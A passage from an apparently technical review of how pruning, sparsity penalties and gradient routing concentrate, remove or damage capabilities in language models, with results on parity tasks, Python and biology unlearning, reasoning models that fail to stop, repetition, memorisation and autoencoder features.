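If the targeted penalty gives better results after deletion than ordinary training, the penalty has made the surviving parameters more capable. If it also beats the decoy, the benefit depends on penalising the parts due for removal rather than on smaller weights in general. The comparison with deletion first shows whether penalising before pruning is worth doing at all. In the earlier two-weight model, a strong targeted penalty and deletion first led to the same final loss. In such a case, capability would still transfer to the surviving parameters, but the penalty would have no practical advantage over retraining after deletion.

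Testing each copy at intervals would also show when any transfer happens. At each checkpoint, the experimenters would measure performance with the chosen parts present and again with them temporarily removed. If capability is moving to the rest of the network, performance without those parts should improve steadily as the penalty acts, and by more than it does under ordinary training. Because the test measures performance, a shift of magnitude between weights alone would not count as transfer.

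The tests should include skills that the training text covers and skills that it does not. For example, if the text consists of English prose and Python programs, there could be separate tests of English, Python, arithmetic and French. If only English and Python showed a gain, the penalty would be protecting only what the training text covers. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds and choices of channels would show whether the differences exceed ordinary variation.

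Sparse autoencoders could help show what had moved, because experimenters could use them to check whether a feature that the penalised parts used to produce still appears once those parts are gone. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that an autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 1B still worked well on a pruned version. It left 1.1 per cent of the variance in activations unexplained in the original model and 2.4 per cent after Wanda had removed half the weights. The tool is less reliable for Gemma 2 2B, where the autoencoder left 26.7 per cent unexplained even in the original. Training also changes activations, so the baseline would have to be the copy with ordinary training.

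Even if the targeted penalty clearly worked better than ordinary training, it would be unclear whether the surviving parameters had taken over knowledge already in the model or learned it again from the training text. Experimenters could test this with invented facts. They would first train the model on several hundred facts about fictional people and keep only those it could no longer reproduce when they deleted the chosen parts. None of these facts would appear in the later training text. If the copy trained with the targeted penalty could still reproduce more of them after deletion than the copy with ordinary training, that knowledge must have come from the model itself.

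## Using penalties to separate one skill from the rest

With DReSS and TRSP, engineers choose which parts of a model to remove and try to preserve every skill. Other researchers start from one skill, such as predicting Python code, and try to gather it into a few components and remove everything else. This could produce smaller specialised models, or models without dangerous knowledge. Test scores straight after pruning are not enough to judge whether a skill is gone, because a network can fail a test even if most of the weights behind the skill survive. Brief retraining gives better evidence. If the skill returns much faster than a network could learn it from scratch, pruning had not fully erased it.

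### Removing code without a penalty

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code from several language models while keeping their ability to predict ordinary text. They used no penalty and no retraining. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activity on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{mean of } |z_n| \text{ on code}}{\text{mean of } |z_n| \text{ on ordinary text} + \epsilon},$$

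where $z_n$ is the neuron's activation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text has a score of about 6. They removed the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating worked slightly better than scoring once, possibly because other neurons can take over when the usual ones are gone.

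OPT-6.7B lost about 80 per cent of its accuracy on code at the cost of 20 per cent of its accuracy on ordinary text. If the loss on ordinary text had to stay within 5 per cent, the loss on code was only about 35 per cent. Pochinkov and Schoots also compared neurons in the feed-forward blocks with those in attention, which are the channels of each head's output. The table gives the largest gap they found between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on ordinary text:

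| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

The feed-forward neurons were more specialised in three of the four models. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, which makes sense if related skills share more neurons.

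Ordinary training evidently leaves code and text partly separated. But we can't tell from these scores whether the pruned models had lost the ability to predict code or could quickly regain it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) cites evidence that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly.

### Two families of parity tasks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, designed an artificial task on which retraining gives a clearer answer. The input has 6 control bits and 18 task bits, and each control bit has three task bits of its own. When a single control bit is on, the correct output is the parity of its three task bits, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. When several are on, the correct output is the parity of all their task bits together.

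For example, suppose control bits 0, 1 and 2 are on and their task bits are 101, 111 and 010. There are six ones, so the answer is "even". A network can find the parity of each group (even, odd, odd) and then combine the three. The first family of tasks contains the three single parities for control bits 0, 1 and 2 and their combination. The second family contains the same tasks for control bits 3, 4 and 5.

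The combined parity is very hard to learn without the single ones. In a larger version of the task, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four single parities and their combination. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the combination, but none did when they trained 40 networks on the combination alone. So if a pruned network regains a combined parity after brief training on that parity alone, it must have kept some of what it had learned before.

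The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on both families, then tried to keep the first family's combined task and remove the second's. They measured how much removing each hidden neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, then pruned the neurons whose removal changed it least. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of retraining restored it even at considerably higher sparsity. When they pruned as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted task, brief retraining often restored part of the unwanted task too.

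The unwanted task was recoverable because some neurons mattered for tasks in both families, so keeping them for the first family preserved part of the second. Nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to keep two skills in separate neurons. The amount of sharing depended on the random seed, and in some networks plain pruning removed the unwanted task permanently.

### What the group lasso erased

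Michaud and colleagues then continued training the original networks on the wanted task alone, with a group lasso penalty. Each group contained a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They used a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.001 and trained for 10,000 steps of 2,000 examples each. Afterward, they could prune more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of sparsity.

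The unwanted skill was erased, as far as retraining could detect. It did not come back even in lightly pruned networks, so the penalised training had probably erased it before pruning began.

The task's design suggests how this happened. While the network trains only on the first family's combined task, control bits 3, 4 and 5 are always zero. The gradient of the task loss for an incoming weight is proportional to its input, so the weights from those three bits receive no gradient from the task. Only the penalty changes them, shrinking them towards zero. Without it, these weights would stay as they were, although changes to other weights could still disrupt the skill. Michaud and colleagues do not report a network trained for the same 10,000 steps without a penalty, which would show how much of the skill's loss was ordinary forgetting.

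It is less clear whether the wanted skill moved. It became more concentrated, since fewer neurons were enough for it after the penalty. The surviving neurons may have taken over functions from other neurons. Or they may already have performed most of the task, and the penalty removed activity that interfered with them. Testing those neurons alone before and after the penalty would help distinguish these cases. Restoring their original weights would then help show whether the changes to those weights mattered.

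### Keeping Python in a language model

The results on more realistic tasks favour plain pruning. Michaud and colleagues first used a classifier of handwritten digits, with 1,200 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, to make smaller networks that only had to recognise even digits. Group lasso pruning and plain pruning with recovery training both reached 97 per cent accuracy with fewer neurons or less data than training a small network from scratch. Both also beat distillation, which trains a small network to match the large one's output probabilities. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, and it often worked best to prune quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy and then train without the penalty.

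They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. Removing feed-forward neurons one at a time to measure their importance would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of each removal. For each neuron, they multiplied every weight by its gradient, as Datta and colleagues did for single weights, then summed the products and used the absolute value as the neuron's score. In the original model, the loss on Python text rose quickly as they removed the lowest-scoring neurons. After 70,000 steps of training on Python with a group lasso, it rose much more slowly, though the loss before pruning was slightly higher.

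This advantage mattered much less after recovery training. The model pruned without a penalty also regained its lost performance with a fairly small amount of further training on Python, and Michaud and colleagues judged this method more efficient. Each penalty run took three days on one A100 GPU, before any recovery training. As in the two-weight model, preparing the weights for deletion helps little if the network can adjust well enough afterwards.

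The choice of which components to remove also mattered little after recovery training. Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's coordinates, either by lowest score or at random. The version pruned by score was better at first. After 5,365 steps of recovery, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats, and by then the randomly pruned version had a loss of 1.301.

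They take this as a sign that the features needed for Python are spread widely across the model, so there is no clear set of "Python neurons" to keep. But inaccurate scores may partly explain the result. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for coordinates of the residual stream, so pruning coordinates by score may have been little better than pruning them at random. Recovery training could also have taught the remaining components to do what the removed ones had done, wherever the skill was before pruning.

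Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, which they list as a limitation, so these results don't show what happened to the models' other skills. A model that could no longer handle French could have the same loss on Python as one that still could. The penalty made the Llama model easier to prune, but there is no evidence that it separated Python from the model's other skills as it separated the two families of parity tasks.

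### Training with sparse weights from the start

Another approach is to keep a model sparse during most of its original training, so that its skills never spread across so many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. They used a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty. After each update, they kept the largest-magnitude weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with fully dense models and gradually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

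A weight at zero could return, because the optimiser still calculated an update for it. If that update made it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weights, it replaced one of them. Magnitude therefore decided which weights survived, but useful weights had all of training to become large. In contrast, pruning a finished model by magnitude may remove small weights that already do something important.

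Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They trained an on-off mask over the model's nodes (neurons, attention channels and connections to the residual stream). When the mask turned a node off, they fixed its activation at its average value. They called the remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them a circuit. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss on the training text.

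In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

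Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary. The model could still do the tasks with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and it performed much worse when they removed the circuit from the full model. One circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

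The limit influenced where these skills formed, but it didn't move them, since there was no finished dense model for them to move from. It also made the models less capable. Among models with the same total number of parameters, including zeros, sparser ones had smaller circuits but higher loss on the training text. Wider models improved this trade-off, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

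### Whether the circuits match the full model

A circuit can perform a task without working the way the full model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. Drori also found several signs that the circuits misrepresented the models.

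Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since training would not have taught the model the nonsense task, the search for a mask must have assembled the circuit from nodes that served other purposes.

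In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence, although in the full model it focused on the name. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

The most direct test used sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender, as intended, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81 per cent on average, but many of these circuits gave it almost none, so they could not have been using the full model's method.

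Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation layer scales up what remains. As a result, a few nodes can look sufficient for a task even if each contributed only a little in the full model. When Drori kept the normalisation layers at their original scale, the circuits became much larger.

Drori attributes these faults to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. Unlike the original, the replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Still, the same problem could affect any search for the smallest part of a network that can do a task. Such a search shows that the part can do the task alone, but not that the full network relies on it in the same way.

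### Removing attention connections after training

A sparsity penalty can also act on the attention connections between tokens. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied one to models after their ordinary training. They gave each connection a gate $A_{ij}$ that is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the query at one position, $k_j$ is the key at another, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely.

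They did not fix the strength of the penalty in advance. Instead, they minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the language-modelling loss below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\,|A| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \le \tau .$$

During training, the balance between the two terms adjusts automatically. If the loss is above the target, reducing it gets more weight, and if the loss is below the target, closing gates does. These are the results:

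| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

For OLMo-7B, the increase in loss corresponds to about 5 per cent higher perplexity, and scores on a range of benchmarks stayed close to the original. In a text of 512 tokens, each head has about 131,000 possible connections from a token to itself or an earlier one. An average head used roughly 580 of these, or just over one per token. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

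This method loses much less capability for the sparsity it achieves than weight-sparse training did, but the two methods limit different things. Draye and colleagues leave the weights dense, and their penalty could even make some weights larger. For a gate to open less than 1 per cent of the time, the product of query and key must be about −5 or lower, which may require larger weights in the query and key matrices. Measuring weight magnitude would not reveal that almost all the connections had closed.

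Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The results fit that conclusion, but the model trained throughout, so the open connections may also have taken over information that the closed ones used to carry. Keeping only the strongest 0.44 per cent of connections in the original model, without further training, would help distinguish these explanations. The study preserves general ability and does not try to separate one skill from another.

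### Directing updates instead of penalising size

Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which text, whatever size the weights become. In its simplest form, each training example $x$ has a mask $m(x)$ with a 1 for every parameter it may change and a 0 for the rest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If texts about biology can change only a small set of neurons, deleting those neurons after training should remove much of what the model learned from them.

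Cloud and colleagues introduced the method with masks on the gradients that flow through activations, instead of on the parameters directly. In their first experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and added an L1 penalty on the code to encourage the halves to specialise. A separate decoder, trained only on the half meant for 5–9, produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half held very little information about them.

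Cloud and colleagues also trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories, routing tokens from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons that they later deleted. When only some of these stories had labels, this method removed the topic more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. They suggest that once the extra neurons contain useful features for forests, the model also uses them on unlabelled forest stories and is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. They call this absorption. The method also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it performed.

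Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found direct evidence of absorption. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and reserved some parameters for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text then produced larger updates, relative to parameter size, in the reserved parameters than in the others, even without a mask.

They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons per layer reserved for biology. After setting these parameters to zero, they fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture that included biology articles and counted the steps it took to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model. They compared this with two filtered models, trained without biology articles, and with RMU, which fine-tunes a trained model to disrupt its internal activations on an unwanted subject.

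| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology or related subjects | 350 |
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 350 |

Deleting the reserved parameters left the model with about as little knowledge of biology as if it had never been trained on the articles. This is strong evidence that the deletion erased the knowledge, though the model was small. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate small module for each subject. At every size tested, switching off a module closely approximated a model trained without that subject's data.

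In these language-model experiments, the skill formed in the reserved parameters during the original training, so it never had to be moved. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it freezes the original weights and routes updates into small added modules. This can confine new learning to those modules, but it does not move what the model already knows.

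*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method intended to relocate knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does, then weakens the originals by scaling them down. In further training, the only experts that hazardous text can change are the copies. General text cannot use the copies and changes only the original experts. Additional loss terms steer hazardous text towards the copies, which engineers can delete before releasing the model.

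Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its accuracy by 48.4 points on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, but changed it by less than 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The full model therefore relied on the new experts for most of its hazardous biology knowledge, which makes REX the clearest case here of a skill changing place after training. However, REX did this by copying experts and erasing the knowledge from the originals through scaling, continued training on general text and a final light round of RMU. The copies began with some of the original knowledge and then trained on more hazardous text, so they may have relearned part of it.

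The removal also withstood fine-tuning better than RMU alone. After 250 million tokens, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent with REX and from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent with RMU, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original model. But REX puts the removable experts back during this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who fine-tuned the released model would not have those experts and might recover more of the knowledge.

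## What pruning does to the capabilities of language models

Unlike the group lasso and REX experiments, ordinary pruning methods do not target particular skills, but they still damage some capabilities at much lower sparsity than others.

### Recalling facts and using the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024) used SparseGPT to prune OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B without retraining them. They compared the models' ability to recall facts from training with their ability to use information in the prompt (in-context learning).

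Most questions test both abilities, so Jin and colleagues built a series of tests that rely less and less on memory. In the closed-book test, the model might have to name the author of *The Eagle Has Landed* without help. In the open-book version, the prompt includes a passage that names Jack Higgins, though the model could still answer from memory. The overriding test prevents this by putting a made-up answer in the passage and counting only that answer as correct. In the last test, the model is given 32 lists of four numbers, labeled by a randomly chosen rule, and has to label a new list, so facts about the world don't help.

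The table gives the highest sparsity at which mean accuracy stayed within 5 per cent of the original. The 5 per cent is relative, so a score of 40 could fall to 38.

| Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (two datasets) | 30%, 40% |
| Open-book questions (two datasets) | 50%, 60% |
| Overriding a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule, a small neural network or a decision tree | 60%, 60%, 70% |

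OPT-30B even improved by 9.7 per cent on the overriding test, perhaps because its weaker memory of the true answer interfered less with its use of the passage.

The rule-learning results are harder to interpret. Guessing gets half the answers right when there are two labels, so a model that scores 65 per cent and loses 3 points has lost a fifth of its margin over guessing. Unpruned OPT models with 1.3 and 30 billion parameters also scored within 1.8 per cent of each other on these tasks, so either the ability needs very few parameters or none of the models was very good at it, though Jin and colleagues checked that the ability survived pruning on a harder version of the linear task. The question-answering results are stronger evidence, because performance on the same kind of question holds up better under pruning when the answer is in the prompt.

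They suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while one general procedure for learning from examples could serve many tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What pruning one kind of matrix shows

The team also pruned the attention and feed-forward matrices separately. *The costs of down-scaling LLMs* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides on the same work, reports that pruning the feed-forward matrices harmed fact recall more than pruning the attention matrices did, but that the choice made much less difference to in-context learning.

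These models have about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so removing the same percentage of each deletes about twice as many feed-forward weights. That could account for some of the extra harm to fact recall. But the imbalance was the same in the tests of in-context learning, where it made little difference, so fact recall does seem to depend relatively more on the feed-forward matrices.

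The slides also describe three ways a capability could respond to pruning. It should decline gradually if it is spread over many weights, fail early if it depends on a vulnerable bottleneck, and last longer if it sits in weights that the method spares or if the network has several copies of it. In-context learning fits the third pattern, but a graph of accuracy against sparsity would look the same whether the capability relied on one small circuit or many redundant copies. Ablating particular components could distinguish these two explanations.

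### Reasoning models and calibration data

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when several of these models were pruned with SparseGPT, the choice of calibration data made a large difference to accuracy. The calibration data was ordinary web text, problem statements, or problem statements followed by the model's own reasoning. The table gives accuracy at 50 per cent sparsity without retraining. R1-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

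| Model and test | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME-25 (harder mathematics) | 66.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 60.0 |

AIME-25 has only 30 problems, so its scores have a standard error of about 9 points. Still, pruning with web text reduced Qwen3-14B's score by more than half on AIME-25 and by only a seventh on MATH-500.

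The likely reason is that a reasoning model mostly processes its own output, and long mathematical reasoning gives its matrices different inputs from web text. Lucas and colleagues confirmed that calibrating on reasoning reduced the error in the pruned model's internal states while it worked through new problems, though it slightly increased the error on the problem statements.

The pruning algorithm matters too. Qwen3-8B scored 96.2 per cent on MATH-500 before pruning. At 50 per cent sparsity, without retraining, it scored 56.4 per cent when pruned with SparseGPT using web text as calibration data, 86.2 per cent with SparseGPT using reasoning data, and 94.0 per cent with another algorithm, ALPS, also using reasoning data. The sparsity at which a capability fails therefore depends on the algorithm and the calibration data, and the thresholds that Jin and colleagues measured might have been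 higher with other calibration data.

Pruning can also make a reasoning model slower. R1-Qwen-7B took 23 minutes on MATH-500 before pruning and 135 minutes after pruning with web text, because it wrote much longer answers. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that answers can lengthen most on easy problems. With a pruning method called RAC-S, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but average reasoning length rose from 386 tokens to 799. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy fell by 14.0 points and length rose by a quarter.

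### Reaching an answer without stopping

Some pruned models reach the right answer and then carry on until they run out of tokens. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, measured how often this happens. They pruned reasoning models with SparseGPT, calibrated on the models' own reasoning, and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. These are the results for R1-Qwen-14B, with the percentage of answers it finished in brackets:

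| Sparsity | MATH-500, harder levels | AIME-25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4 (99.0) | 54.2 (87.5) | 73.2 (90.8) |
| 50% | 82.4 (95.4) | 35.8 (63.3) | 62.4 (75.8) |
| 60% | 67.6 (80.2) | 26.7 (39.2) | 37.6 (46.6) |

At 50 per cent sparsity, R1-Qwen-7B still solved 91.7 per cent of the MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model had solved, but at 60 per cent sparsity it solved only 77.8 per cent. Unfinished answers rose from 3.8 to 16.8 per cent, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 per cent. Allowing four times as many tokens yielded at most three more correct answers in any setting tested.

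At 60 per cent sparsity, about 40 per cent of the unfinished MATH-500 attempts contained the correct answer, typically in the first eighth of the text. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage is a failure to stop rather than a failure to reason. This may understate the damage to reasoning, because a model that writes down several candidate answers may be unable to identify the correct one. Even if every such attempt counted as correct, R1-Qwen-14B would score about 75 per cent on MATH-500, well below the original model's 88.4.

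To find out why the models don't stop, Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned R1-Qwen-7B the unpruned model's reasoning on AIME-25. They then measured the probability it assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the unpruned model had stopped. This was 0.998 at 50 per cent sparsity, 0.957 at 60 per cent and 0.036 at 70 per cent. So up to 60 per cent, the model can identify a good place to stop, but its own reasoning often loops instead of reaching one. At 60 per cent, a repeated paragraph was followed by another about a third of the time, compared with 3 per cent in the unpruned model.

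The remedy adds a vector to the residual stream as the model writes, without changing any weights. The vector is the average difference in internal state between continuations that finish and ones that do not. This raised R1-Qwen-14B's mean score on the three tests from 60.2 to 63.9 at 50 per cent sparsity and from 44.0 to 47.1 at 60 per cent. The original model scored 71.9, so the remedy recovered about a third of the loss at 50 per cent sparsity and a ninth at 60 per cent.

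At the higher sparsity, retraining the surviving weights with LoRA raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.6 to 51.8, while the added vector raised it to only 42.9. All the models in this study have at most 14 billion parameters. They learned to reason from examples, so models trained to reason by trial and error could fail differently.

### Why perplexity and multiple-choice tests miss these failures

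Neither perplexity nor the usual kind of multiple-choice test lets a model's mistakes accumulate. To measure perplexity, researchers have the model predict each token of an existing text, and every prediction starts from the correct preceding text, even if the model got earlier tokens wrong. Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to a few given answers, so the model does not have to write anything.

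Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied models that get stuck repeating a phrase. They gave Llama models the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had them write 200 more. The pruned versions had already had recovery training on Alpaca. These are the percentages of outputs that mostly consisted of repetition:

| Model | Random sampling | Always choosing the likeliest token |
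|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9 | 26.6 |
| Parts of each layer removed | 12.4 | 63.1 |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4 | 63.7 |

The unpruned model apparently did not have the Alpaca training, so some of the difference could come from that.

Lee and colleagues explain how small changes in probability can have such a large effect. Suppose the model is in a loop. Let $a$ be the total probability of the likely next tokens that continue it, and $e$ the total probability of the likely ones that escape. If the model samples only from these tokens, the chance that it stays in the loop for one more step is

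$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e} .$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $e = 0.3$, $\rho$ is 0.67, and the chance of staying in the loop for ten steps is 1.7 per cent. If pruning lowers $e$ to 0.1, $\rho$ rises to 0.86 and the chance of staying for ten steps rises to 21 per cent. This would barely change perplexity on ordinary text, since few human-written passages contain such loops.

Averages over several multiple-choice tests can hide losses as well. Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, removed half of Llama3-8B's weights with Wanda, and perplexity rose from 5.54 to 9.06. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 64.5 to 63.7 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 52.0 to 28.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The measures also disagreed in DReSS, where accuracy fell at pruning levels that hardly changed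 perplexity.

### Which layers support which capabilities

Removing one layer at a time shows that the important layers differ between tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. Removing most layers had little effect on the quality of news summaries, though removing any of a few layers disrupted all text generation. Scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell sharply when certain layers were removed, and these layers differed between models.

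Qwen and Llama still wrote fluently without the layers whose removal lowered their scores most, so repetitive text did not explain those drops. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled on after giving valid answers, but its scores did not drop.

Pruned models made some very basic errors. One worked through a word problem correctly until it multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To separate arithmetic from the ability to write a long solution, Shrestha and colleagues asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy even on this test. After layer 23 was removed, Qwen wrote many programs with unbalanced parentheses.

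This does not prove that Llama's middle layers perform arithmetic. They might instead prepare information that later layers use to calculate. Removing a layer also changes the input to every layer after it, so some of the damage could come from later layers receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Wang and colleagues compared layers without removing any. They scored each weight's importance by multiplying it by its gradient, as Datta and colleagues did, and compared the patterns of important weights between tasks. In Llama2-7B, the patterns for reading questions, exam questions and programming were similar in roughly the first 12 of 32 layers and less similar in later ones. These tasks thus seem to share more of their computation in early layers.

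They used a related measure, the number of influential weights in each layer, to set how much Wanda removed from each. With half of all weights removed, this lowered perplexity slightly on all four models they tested. MMLU accuracy rose from 20.7 to 28.5 per cent on Llama-7B but fell from 37.1 to 34.0 on Llama2-7B. These differences are weak evidence of a real change, because the scores are consistent with only 256 questions per test, which would give a standard error of about 3 points.

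### Memorised passages and rare knowledge

If facts take up parameters, pruning might remove rare knowledge first. The closest evidence is about passages that models can reproduce word for word. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that lightly pruning every layer of Pythia-160m cut the share of test passages the model could reproduce by more than three-quarters, from 0.008 to 0.0018. Perplexity rose by 12 per cent, from 24.41 to 27.45. The same pruning raised Pythia-12B's perplexity by only 8 per cent.

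*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models greatly reduced memorisation while maintaining performance on the benchmark used to identify those heads. Removing random heads could reduce memorisation even more. GPT-2-XL reproduced 473 passages after redundant heads were removed and 330 after random heads were removed, but random removal raised its perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82.

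These results can be explained without assuming that memorised passages are stored in a special set of weights. Reproducing a passage exactly is a demanding test because every token has to be right. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 reproduces the passage 61 per cent of the time. At 0.97, it does so 22 per cent of the time, although perplexity on the passage is only 2 per cent higher. A model that can no longer recite a text may still know the facts in it. A more direct test would group closed-book questions by how often their answers appear in the training data and compare how quickly accuracy declines in each group.

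### Changes in a pruned model's features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for changes that test scores miss. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, took autoencoders trained on unpruned models and applied them to pruned versions. One of their tests concerns a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender. In the unpruned model, switching off certain features reduces this reliance on gender. If pruning has disrupted those features, switching them off should have less effect. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B at 50 per cent sparsity, where higher means that the intervention works better:

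| Layers | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.171 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.133 |
| 9–17 | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| 18–25 | 0.389 | 0.319 | 0.374 | 0.361 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the score in the middle layers by 57 per cent, but a general measure of how well the autoencoder preserved the model's predictions fell by only 2.5 per cent there. An aggregate score can therefore hide damage to features as well as to capabilities.

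Gupte and colleagues prove that the extra error of a fixed autoencoder has an upper limit that depends on

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2 ,$$

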